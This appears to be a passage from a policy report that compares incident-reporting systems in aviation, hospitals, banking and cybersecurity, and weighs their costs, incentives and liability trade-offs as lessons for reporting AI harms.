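A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can describe what happened on a form and send it to NASA online or by post. Most reports now go first to the airline's own safety programme, which forwards a copy to NASA. NASA expects 126,000 aviation reports each year, 107,100 of them by this route, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the paperwork.

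According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They group reports about the same event and pick out those that deserve a full analysis. If a report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, they can send an alert to whoever can correct it. They may also phone the reporter to clear up a detail.

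NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it without keeping a copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved and add the account to a public database, and NASA destroys the original. Investigators then lose the chance to ask the reporter further questions. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

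### What the immunity covers

The stamped strip is valuable to a pilot who has broken a rule. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
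- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when the pilot should have noticed it.

The protection is therefore narrower than the word "immunity" suggests. A pilot who deliberately flies through closed airspace gains no protection by reporting it. The system also does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA waives only its own penalties. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the system also protects against civil liability, but the circular contains no promise about private lawsuits. A plaintiff would struggle to use a nameless report whose original no longer exists, but could still sue over the event.

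### Volume and cost

In its early days NASA received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 8,841 a month, and the total now exceeds 2.3 million. Airlines made reporting easier by forwarding copies automatically, and people fly much more than they did in 1976, so the growth doesn't show that safety declined. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, the annual number of reports fell from about 108,000 to 66,000. The FAA warns that knowledge of the system and motivation to report differ between groups, so the reports are useful for finding hazards but generally unsuitable for measuring trends.

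NASA pays a contractor about $3 million a year to process the reports. It estimates that each takes half an hour to write. The filing gives two figures for the value of reporters' time, including a small railway programme: $2.3 million in the text and $3.3 million in the table below it. The table's arithmetic is correct, and aviation's share of the larger figure is about $3.2 million. These estimates allow a rough comparison with the crash reports for automated vehicles:

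| | Aviation reports | Automated-vehicle crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports per year | 126,000 | 9,574 |
| Reporter's time per report | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Reporter's cost per report | $26 | $253 |
| Government's cost per report | $24 | $74 |

The aviation system costs about $6.2 million a year, or $50 per report. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the system would break even by preventing two deaths every three years. The true cost is higher because these figures leave out what airlines spend on their own safety programmes. But it takes much less work for an individual to describe an event from memory than for a company to report a crash.

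Most reports lead to no alert. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, about one for every 280 reports. At the recent rate of roughly 320 alerts a year, each one costs nearly $20,000. That is a crude measure, since pilots can also learn from the reports directly. NASA publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter that people open more than 1.5 million times a year, and pilots who recognise a familiar mistake in it can fly more carefully without waiting for a regulator to act.

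### Evidence that the reports make flying safer

Some repairs are easy to trace to a particular alert. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert led an FAA office to correct a chart that showed aircraft circling in the wrong direction. A third described an issue with ramp procedures in Charlotte that the airport already knew about. NASA cannot order repairs, and an earlier edition of its *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that recipients answered only 24 to 36 percent of NASA's alerts each year from 1999 to 2006. Recipients could have fixed problems without writing back, so the share of alerts that led to action is unknown.

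NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question a captain who may be wrong. These changes probably saved many lives, but accident investigators were also pressing for similar ones, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

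The long decline in airline deaths is limited evidence for the reporting system, because the accident rate was already falling before 1976. Engines became more reliable, simulators let crews practise emergencies, new instruments warned pilots when they were too close to the ground or other aircraft, and investigators learned from crashes. The system also started across the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of American airlines without it. NASA received 640 comments when it invited them in 2025, and they were overwhelmingly in favour, but AOPA had encouraged pilots to write in, and people who value a programme are the most likely to defend it. One commenter called the system probably the most important advance in aviation safety since seat belts.

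*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides a better test of whether airlines learn from events that cause no harm. It uses data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and a statistical model that allows for lasting differences between companies. Airlines improved after accidents, their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

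The study did not test NASA's system, but it suggests that recording near misses does little good until someone explains why an apparently uneventful flight was nearly a disaster. NASA's analysts provide some of that explanation, but only for events that people choose to report. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, which evaluates 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots, found that confidentiality helped airlines learn. But how often pilots reported an incident depended on the kind of error behind it, and lessons were particularly scarce for incidents caused by poor decisions.

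Good data can also go unused. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such crashes, then examined records from before the collision. Michigan Public (2025) reports that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters came close to each other near the airport 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The number of commercial take-offs and landings was also known to be 944,179, which gives a rate of about one of these very close encounters for every 11,000 take-offs and landings.

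Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Homendy (2026) later told Congress, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that a helicopter on the route along the river's eastern shore, flying at the highest recommended altitude, would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on one of the runways. The FAA's rules required annual reviews of such routes, but the agency could not produce records of any review of this one. The NTSB included the failure to evaluate available data in its finding on the probable cause.

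The remedy was easy. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. The earlier reports could have justified the same decision, but the FAA got almost no benefit from them. People also still had reasons not to report, despite immunity from penalties. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* describes hearing testimony in which a witness said that air traffic managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

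### How much hospital reporting misses

Hospitals keep a written record of what happened to each patient, so researchers can check staff's incident reports against it. Aviation mostly lacks an equivalent record. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (2007), Sari, Sheldon and colleagues made this comparison for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Reviewers read the patients' notes for incidents, and the researchers compared the results with the reports that staff had filed about the same patients.

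The two sources together contained 324 incidents. The reviewers alone found 270, the staff reports alone contained 21, and 33 appeared in both. Staff had reported 54 of the 324, or 17 percent. The reporting system picked up an even smaller share of the cases involving harm, catching six of the 110 admissions in which at least one incident harmed the patient.

Even 17 percent may be too generous, because both sources can miss the same incident. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Here the reviewers found 303 incidents in all, including 33 of the 54 that staff had reported. If they found the same share of every other incident, the total would be:

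303 × 54 / 33 ≈ 496

The capture rate would then be 54 out of 496, or 11 percent. This assumes that an incident is equally likely to appear in the notes whether or not staff reported it, which may be wrong, since the notes covered every harmful admission and the reports covered very few. If the two sources tend to include different incidents, the true total is below 496 and the capture rate is between 11 and 17 percent.

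A larger American study reached a similar figure. The inspector general of the US health department had already found that 13.5 percent of hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered an adverse event. The finding came from a random sample of 780 patients out of nearly a million, according to *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events* (Roehr, 2012). For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012), the inspector general's staff then checked whether the hospitals' own incident reporting systems had recorded the harm. All 189 hospitals in the sample had such a system, and their administrators relied heavily on it to find problems, but the systems had captured an estimated 14 percent of harmful events.

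Paul Levy, a former hospital chief executive, reproduces the figures for what happened next in Levy (2012), in *Tracking Adverse Events*. Of 40 reported events, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. Applied to 100 events that harmed patients, these proportions give:

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm occurred | 100 |
| Staff reported it | 14 |
| The hospital investigated | 10 |
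| The hospital changed a policy | Fewer than 2 |

Better reporting would help only at the first step. If staff had reported every event and hospitals had changed policies after the same share of reports, about 12 or 13 in 100 events would have led to a change. That share would probably have dropped, since the same investigators would have had seven times as many cases. Some events may also have required no new policy, because a nurse had failed to follow a sound one.

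Fear of blame explains less of the underreporting in hospitals than people often assume. *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says* reports that, according to administrators, staff did not think 61 percent of all harmful events were reportable. Staff also failed to report another 25 percent, though they usually reported events of that kind. A nurse who sees a bad drug reaction as an ordinary complication will not report it, even if reporting is safe. A promise of immunity might have helped with some of the 25 percent, but a clearer reporting threshold would have helped with the rest. These are administrators' judgements, though, and a frightened employee may find it easier to say that an event did not seem reportable than to admit fear.

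Several things could explain why aviation does better. Pilots get something useful in return for a report, while hospital employees usually get nothing. Nurses also report to an employer who can discipline them, whereas pilots report to an outside body. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, too. But the comparison is incomplete, because nobody can calculate a capture rate for NASA's system from its 126,000 reports a year without knowing how many reportable events occurred. The true rate could also be low.

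### Too many reports and too few investigations

In *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines handle near misses, argued that hospitals had copied only the visible part of aviation's system. They encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated a high number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. Macrae thought hospitals collected too many reports and did too little with them. Airline safety teams treated a report as a reason to investigate, and focused on the events that seemed new or most revealing. Hospitals tended to add reports to a database and look for trends, although the data were too incomplete to show any.

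Dixon and Frase compared industries and found that voluntary reporting in health care missed many incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Transport, by contrast, also had independent boards to find the causes of serious accidents, and Dixon and Frase want a similar board for AI.

The staff time that a large hospital reporting system takes is easy to underestimate because most of the tasks are short. Suppose a hospital's staff file 10,000 reports a year. If each report takes half an hour to write, as in aviation, and a manager spends 15 minutes reading it, the total is 7,500 hours a year, the work of about four full-time employees. If a proper investigation takes 40 hours, the hospital could have carried out 187 in that time. Halving the number of reports would free enough time for about 94 investigations, which would be worthwhile if the reports dropped were the trivial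 ones.

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the half hour, but real totals are large. ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, says that it and a sister institute have gathered more than 8 million safety reports from American health-care providers. If each report took half an hour, staff spent 4 million hours writing them. At the $60 an hour that NASA assumes for skilled workers, that time is worth $240 million. The programme would have to prevent 24 deaths over its lifetime to repay this, and it may easily have done so. But $30 a report is a small cost only if someone can use a reasonable share of the reports.

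Trivial reports also wear down the people who read them. Homendy's testimony describes the same effect in control towers, where software warns of possible collisions. Researchers have estimated that 81 to 87 percent of these warnings are a nuisance, and people who hear so many may respond poorly to a critical one. Controllers at Reagan National heard them often, and in the half hour before the 2025 collision, a warning was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio calls.

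Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend starting an AI incident reporting system with a short list of severe events that developers must report, and letting people report milder ones voluntarily. This would limit the workload, but it would leave the common, moderate harms that sceptics care about to voluntary reporting, which captures the smallest share of events.

### Reports on medical AI

The existing scheme for reporting medical device failures already covers medical AI. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues propose using this scheme for reports about AI devices so that hospitals don't have to fill out a second form.

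A form designed for pumps and implants may not show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged 108 of the events, about a quarter, potentially related to the AI. For 148, more than a third, the report contained too little information to tell. Counting only the 108 would probably understate the harm from AI, but counting every report would exaggerate it, because a device that uses AI can also fail for other reasons, such as a broken cable.

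Many AI tools in hospitals, such as software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation, are not regulated devices. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has been a free and confidential service for reporting faulty medical technology since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI widened it to cover errors and near misses involving AI. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, they can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

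ECRI's reply to the person reporting may matter as much as the confidentiality it offers. Voluntary reporting depends on people believing that a report will produce a meaningful response, as Pierobon (2026) argues about aviation in *Trusting the Process*. It is too early to tell how many clinicians will use the wider network.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or legal compliance. Over the previous year, 31 percent had seen AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and specialised to give a national rate. The people who were unsure are the most informative group, because someone who cannot tell whether the AI made a mistake will not report it. For example, if note-taking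 software inserts a false sentence into a patient's record, the next doctor may assume that a colleague wrote it.

Fear of blame does not cause this kind of underreporting. To reduce it, a hospital would have to label which parts of a record came from AI and check a sample of them against the recordings. That would cost far more than a reporting form, but it would also let the hospital estimate what share of the AI-written parts contain errors.

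### Lawsuits and the cost of honesty

AI developers have the technical knowledge that clinicians lack, but they have other reasons to keep quiet. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concludes that this has not happened as intended and blames liability law. People who sue for damages have to show harm, and an honest incident record gives them evidence of it.

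McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. Companies do keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises them to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing information about.

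This advice could make each company's products safer, but it would leave the industry in roughly the same position as the airlines in 1974, when one airline's pilots knew about the dangerous approach to Dulles but TWA's did not.

Casper and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same legal facts. They argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies more careful, because a jury will be harsh on a company whose records show that it knew of a danger and did nothing. On this view, the remedy for missing records is a legal duty to keep them.

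The two views imply very different costs. Suppose a company spends $250 writing up a failure, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the document later adds $5 million to a damages award. The expected legal cost is $5,000, 20 times the cost of writing the document. If McGregor is right, estimates based on staff time leave out most of a report's cost to the company, and a voluntary system will receive almost no reports, even if the form is short.

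Society as a whole loses the lawyers' fees but not the damages, which go to people the product injured. Casper and colleagues can therefore treat the $5,000 mainly as an incentive to prevent the failure. Immunity would save the company that amount, but at the expense of injured people if they lost the evidence for their claims.

Whether legal protection or the threat of lawsuits prevents more harm depends on how many faults a company records and what share of those it repairs. Under the threat of lawsuits, a company with 100 faults might record only 20 but repair 18 of them. With legal protection, it might record 70 and, having less to fear, repair half of them, or 35. Protection would then prevent more harm, but the threat of lawsuits would prevent more if the protected company repaired fewer than about 26 percent of the 70 faults it recorded.

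Aviation offers some support for the first half of McGregor's case, that people record more when they are protected. NASA expects that ending the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data, though it has never had to test this. The unanswered alerts and the ignored records from Reagan National give reason to doubt that recording a problem automatically leads to its repair.

Aviation is also an inexact precedent for AI companies. McGregor credits its success to a blameless culture in which the first failure is a chance to learn. But NASA's system mainly protects individuals, who gain little from a mistake and may die from it, whereas a company may profit from releasing a product early. The system also excludes accidents, the events most likely to lead to a lawsuit. According to NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the vast majority of aviation incidents involve no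 liability. McGregor wants companies to share records of actual harm, for which aviation offers no confidentiality.

Several designs could partly address both arguments. Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour under which regulators would not punish companies that report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. A legislature could go further and bar plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses, much as the FAA can still pursue a violation it learns about elsewhere. It could also protect an engineer who reports a fault, but not the employer. Heavy fines for failing to report are a blunter alternative, and they have led banks to file large numbers of defensive reports.

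Protecting reports of near misses would have the smallest downside. If a developer catches a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone, there is no victim whose claim the protection could weaken. The main drawback is that a careless company might escape a penalty, and the FAA's conditions limit this by excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent record of breaking the rules.

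## Bank and cyber-incident reports: what a broad duty to report costs

NASA obtains aviation reports by protecting the people who send them. American banks report suspicious customers because regulators can fine them heavily if they don't, and the government receives so many reports that the volume is itself a problem. The United States is also preparing a rule that would require about 316,000 organisations to report serious cyberattacks. The government expects these organisations to spend far more on reading the rule than on writing the reports.

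### Reports on suspicious customers

American banks file a currency transaction report on almost any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals know the figure and split up their deposits to stay below it. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report when they think a transaction may involve crime, generally if it is worth $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot learn exactly what to avoid. Both reports go to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, which shares them with investigators.

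A bank that fails to report can face a large fine, although regulators formally punish it for poor detection procedures. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) lists fines of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth. Regulators do not fine banks for reporting innocent customers, who have included the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. Banks also face pressure from routine inspections. GAO found that regulators cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year for violating the law that requires these reports, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Only a small share of the violations involved weaknesses that could require a regulator to take formal action.

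FinCEN counted nearly 700,000 suspicious activity reports from banks and other financial businesses in 2004 and about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Part of the early growth came from extending the duty to report to casinos and money transmitters. At 11 institutions that GAO examined, reporting made up 28 percent of the cost of complying with the law.

It is much harder to find out how many of the reports investigators use. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and said that a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports had led to any follow-up from law enforcement. This probably understates how many reports investigators use, because they can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

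GAO found a similar figure for cash reports. Law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's database to access about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This is weak evidence of how often they use suspicious activity reports, which banks file only when something seems wrong. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not risen with inflation. If it had, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer cash reports in each year since 2014. A threshold in an AI law could become outdated in the same way, whether it is an amount of damage or of computing power.

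The government's own statistics have not settled how useful the reports are. FinCEN receives only limited data from the police on how they use the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Congress told the Justice Department to publish figures every year, but GAO found that the office drafting the first annual report had not consulted the department's statistical official. Banks say the reports do little to catch money launderers and the police oppose any cut, but neither side has had to test its view against a reliable count of the cases in which a report helped.

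### How fines make reports less useful

Takáts, an economist, built a mathematical model of this system; the journal version is Takáts (2011). In the model, a bank pays to check a transfer, gets an imperfect indication of whether it is criminal, and decides whether to report it. The authority sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report. The bank loses only the time spent on a needless report.

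Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are money laundering, and its checks are right 90 percent of the time. They flag 9 of the 10 criminal transfers and 99 of the 990 innocent ones, or 108 in all. One in 12 of the flagged transfers is criminal, compared with one in 892 of the others. A check costs $10 and a report costs $100. If the bank fails to report a criminal transfer, the authority has a 1 percent chance of finding out.

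The bank will not report an unflagged transfer as long as the expected fine is less than the cost of a report:

fine × 1/892 × 1/100 < $100

This is true for fines up to about $8.9 million. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting everything. A fine can also be too low to make the bank check its transfers. Checking them all and reporting the flagged ones costs $20,800 and reduces the number of unreported criminal transfers from ten to one. This saves the bank money only if the fine is more than about $231,000.

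If the authority has enough staff to investigate 60 transfers, the results are:

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Reports | Criminal transfers found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $231,000 | Checks nothing | 0 | 0.6 |
| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Reports flagged transfers | 108 | 5 |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 0.6 |

With a very high fine, the authority does no better than it would by picking transfers at random, and the bank has spent $110,000 on checks and reports. In Takáts's model, the authority chooses how much to investigate, but the conclusion is the same. When banks report everything, prosecutions fall back to the level they would reach with no reports.

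The model complicates the argument that AI harms are worth recording because reports are cheap. In the model, the cost of writing a report keeps the bank from reporting everything. If software reduced that cost from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine passed $892,000.

The simplest remedy is a lower fine. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report and giving those with a good reporting record a "safe harbor", a period in which regulators promise not to fine them. In the example, a $200 fee would raise the highest workable fine from $8.9 million to about $26.8 million. The government could return the fees to the industry, as long as a bank's share did not depend on how many reports it sent.

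The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. The authority would then investigate more, so a bank that failed to report would be more likely to get caught. If that chance doubled from 1 to 2 percent, the highest workable fine would halve. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased investigations but also raised fines.

These results depend on the authority being unable to tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. If each report included an honest rating of how strong the suspicion was, the authority could start with the 108 flagged transfers even after receiving all 1,000.

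American data fit the model reasonably well. Fines and related payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual filings of suspicious activity reports by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered.

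Evidence from Italy is more encouraging about enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that, allowing for other influences, inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. It suggests that a regulator can push firms to report more without being overwhelmed by useless reports.

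### The American cyber-incident law

In 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable a victim's computers and demand payment, shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. Congress responded in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The law will require covered organisations to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed to warn other potential victims.

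Congress left CISA to decide most of the details. Its proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), covers 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance. Every organisation in them that is too large to count as a small business would have to report, as would many smaller ones, such as certain water utilities and defence contractors. An incident would qualify if it did any of the following:

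- caused a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems
- seriously affected the safety and resilience of operations
- disrupted business or the delivery of goods and services
- gave someone unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud company

CISA estimated that 316,244 organisations would send 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, or roughly 26,000 a year once reporting began. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years:

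| Cost, 2023 to 2033 | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff and technology | 1,175 | 45% |
| Organisations reading the rule | 1,056 | 40% |
| Keeping records of incidents | 306 | 12% |
| Preparing and sending reports | 79 | 3% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | 4 | Under 1% |

A report would cost about $376 to prepare, close to the lower estimate for vehicle crash reports. With all other costs included, the total is about $12,400, so preparation accounts for only about 3 percent of the burden.

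Organisations would do most of the reading in the first two years. CISA expected about 12.9 million organisations to spend time on the rule, mostly to find out that it did not apply to them. Organisations outside the rule would spend $432 million, more than five times the cost of preparing all the reports. These estimates are uncertain, and CISA put the total cost to industry at between $1.2 billion and $3.2 billion.

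The government's share is large because CISA plans to do much more with each report than the road safety regulator or NASA does. Its planned budget of $115.9 million a year, or about $4,400 per report, would pay for technology and for staff to analyse attacks, send warnings and help victims. CISA says it would incur much of this cost regardless of how many organisations had to report.

### What the rule would have to prevent

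CISA considered a break-even analysis, but published only some figures for it and asked the public to comment. The rule would cost $244.6 million a year, after spreading the total over the period and discounting later costs. The number of incidents it would have to prevent depends on how much each one costs:

| Loss per incident | Incidents to prevent each year | Reports received per incident prevented |
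|---|---|---|
| $266,000, a typical cyber incident | 920 | 29 |
| $52 million, more than 95 percent of incidents cost | 5 | 5,600 |
| $82 million, the median for business interruptions in another study | 3 | 8,800 |

CISA leaned towards $52 million because the rule covers only substantial incidents. That may be too high, since the figure comes from 1,893 incidents with known losses, mostly in the United States, and large losses are probably more likely to become public. CISA also classed 310,855 of the covered organisations as small, according to CRN's *CISA*, and few of them could lose $52 million. The true break-even number is therefore probably well above five a year.

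Even 920 may be achievable, because one report can lead to a warning that protects many organisations. CISA cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that organisations were about 4.7 times as likely to fix a software flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert or advisory about it. They were about 2.7 times as likely to do so if the flaw had received sustained attention on social media. CISA presumably chooses the most dangerous flaws for its alerts, and organisations might have hurried to fix some of them anyway. Still, banks have not been able to get evidence this good that people act on their reports.

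The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the rule's cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years with estimated American losses from cybercrime of more than $450 billion in 2024 alone. At that level of losses, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced annual losses by about 0.05 percent. But the $450 billion presumably includes many crimes that these reports would do little to prevent, such as frauds against individuals.

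CISA already learns about some attacks without the rule, so only the additional reports should count as a benefit. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements existed before the rule. The organisations it covers include 72,000 defence contractors that already report to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

### Objections and delays

Companies objected most to the number of organisations covered, the broad definition of an incident and the overlap with other rules. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for the heads of large companies, urged CISA in its *Comments on 89 Fed. Reg. 23644* to avoid redundant reports and concentrate on the incidents with the greatest impact. The law excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it has already sent similar information to another federal agency, but only if that agency has agreed to share it with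 CISA. In its 2024 proposal, CISA identified no existing requirement that would qualify.

At public meetings CISA held in June 2026, several participants warned that it would receive too many reports of little value. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that an attack could qualify for reporting even if it affected no critical system. CISA replies that a narrow rule would give it too few reports to identify trends, and that technology can help it handle a large number.

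CISA estimates that it would receive 26,000 reports a year, or about 100 each working day, which seems manageable with $4,400 to spend on each. Organisations would also have less reason than banks to report everything. CISA can demand information and issue subpoenas, but it expected to issue only five a year. The law also bars regulators from taking enforcement action based on what a report says. CISA's estimate of the number of reports could easily be wrong, though, because no comparable system exists.

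Another objection is that the reports could describe a company's defences and unfixed weaknesses, which would give a list of targets to anyone who broke into CISA's files. Reports about AI could create the same danger if they explained how someone had bypassed a model's safeguards.

The law required a final rule by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). A lapse in government funding had delayed the public meetings. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and welcomed the delay, while the House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish promptly, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

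CISA missed its September target too, but sent a final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and the final text was not public. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. By then almost five years will have passed without any compulsory reports under the law. CISA budgeted $34.5 million for the work in 2023 and requested another $97.7 million for 2024. A broad duty may therefore be a slow way to start for people who want to record AI harms before the evidence disappears.

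### A few AI developers or millions of AI users

A reporting duty limited to the developers of the most advanced AI models would avoid most of the cost of reading the rule. Suppose 12 companies each sent 20 reports a year and spent $10,000 per report, enough for some investigation. Together they would spend $2.4 million a year, about 1 percent of the annual cost of the cyber rule. The office receiving the reports might cost more than that, since it would need experts and secure computers even if few reports arrived.

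A duty that applied to every business using AI would be more like CIRCIA. Based on CISA's figures, an organisation outside its rule would spend roughly $33 finding out whether it had to report. If 10 million businesses each spent that much, the total would be $330 million before anyone reported an incident. Matias and Zhang have good reasons for wanting information from beyond the largest laboratories, but making every business report would be an expensive way to get it. A simple test of who must report would reduce the cost.

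Over-reporting is also easier to prevent when only a dozen companies report. An official can phone a developer and ask which of its reports matter most, so a report need not be the bare alarm that Takáts assumes. But each developer may have many millions of users. If a law heavily fined developers for every dangerous user they failed to report, their software could flag and report enormous numbers of people. Developers would then be in much the same position as banks, which report on their customers.

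A developer that reports its own failure has more to lose than a bank that reports a customer's transfer. In the earlier example of a document that might later be used in court, the expected legal cost was $5,000, which would raise the developer's cost per report from $100 to $5,100. With a $2 million fine, the bank reports only its flagged transfers, but a developer with the same odds would not report even a flagged failure, because the expected fine for hiding it is only about $1,700. The fine would have to exceed about $6.2 million for the developer to find it worthwhile to look for failures and report them.

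Takáts recommends lower fines because banks are honest informants rather than the criminals. That reasoning may apply to an AI company reporting a dangerous user, but a low fine could leave the company with little reason to report a dangerous fault in its own model.

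## Industrial accident records: whether small harms foretell disasters

Most faults an AI developer could report today have done only modest harm. People who fear a catastrophe still want them recorded, largely because they expect small failures to warn of big ones. Factories, mines and refineries have kept accident records for about a century, which is long enough to test that expectation.

### Heinrich's triangle

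In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company, published a book on preventing industrial accidents. Its best-known claim, as Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* summarises it, is that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, proposed a four-level version, with 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Bird expected the figures to differ between workplaces and over time, according to *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016).

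Many managers concluded that halving small accidents would also halve deaths, but this follows only if the small accidents and the fatal ones have the same causes. If they do, recording small harms is useful for preventing deaths, because small harms happen often enough to study. A loose stair carpet, for example, may make hundreds of people stumble, break a few wrists and eventually kill someone. Nailing it down prevents all of these harms, but it doesn't prevent deaths from a leaking gas pipe.

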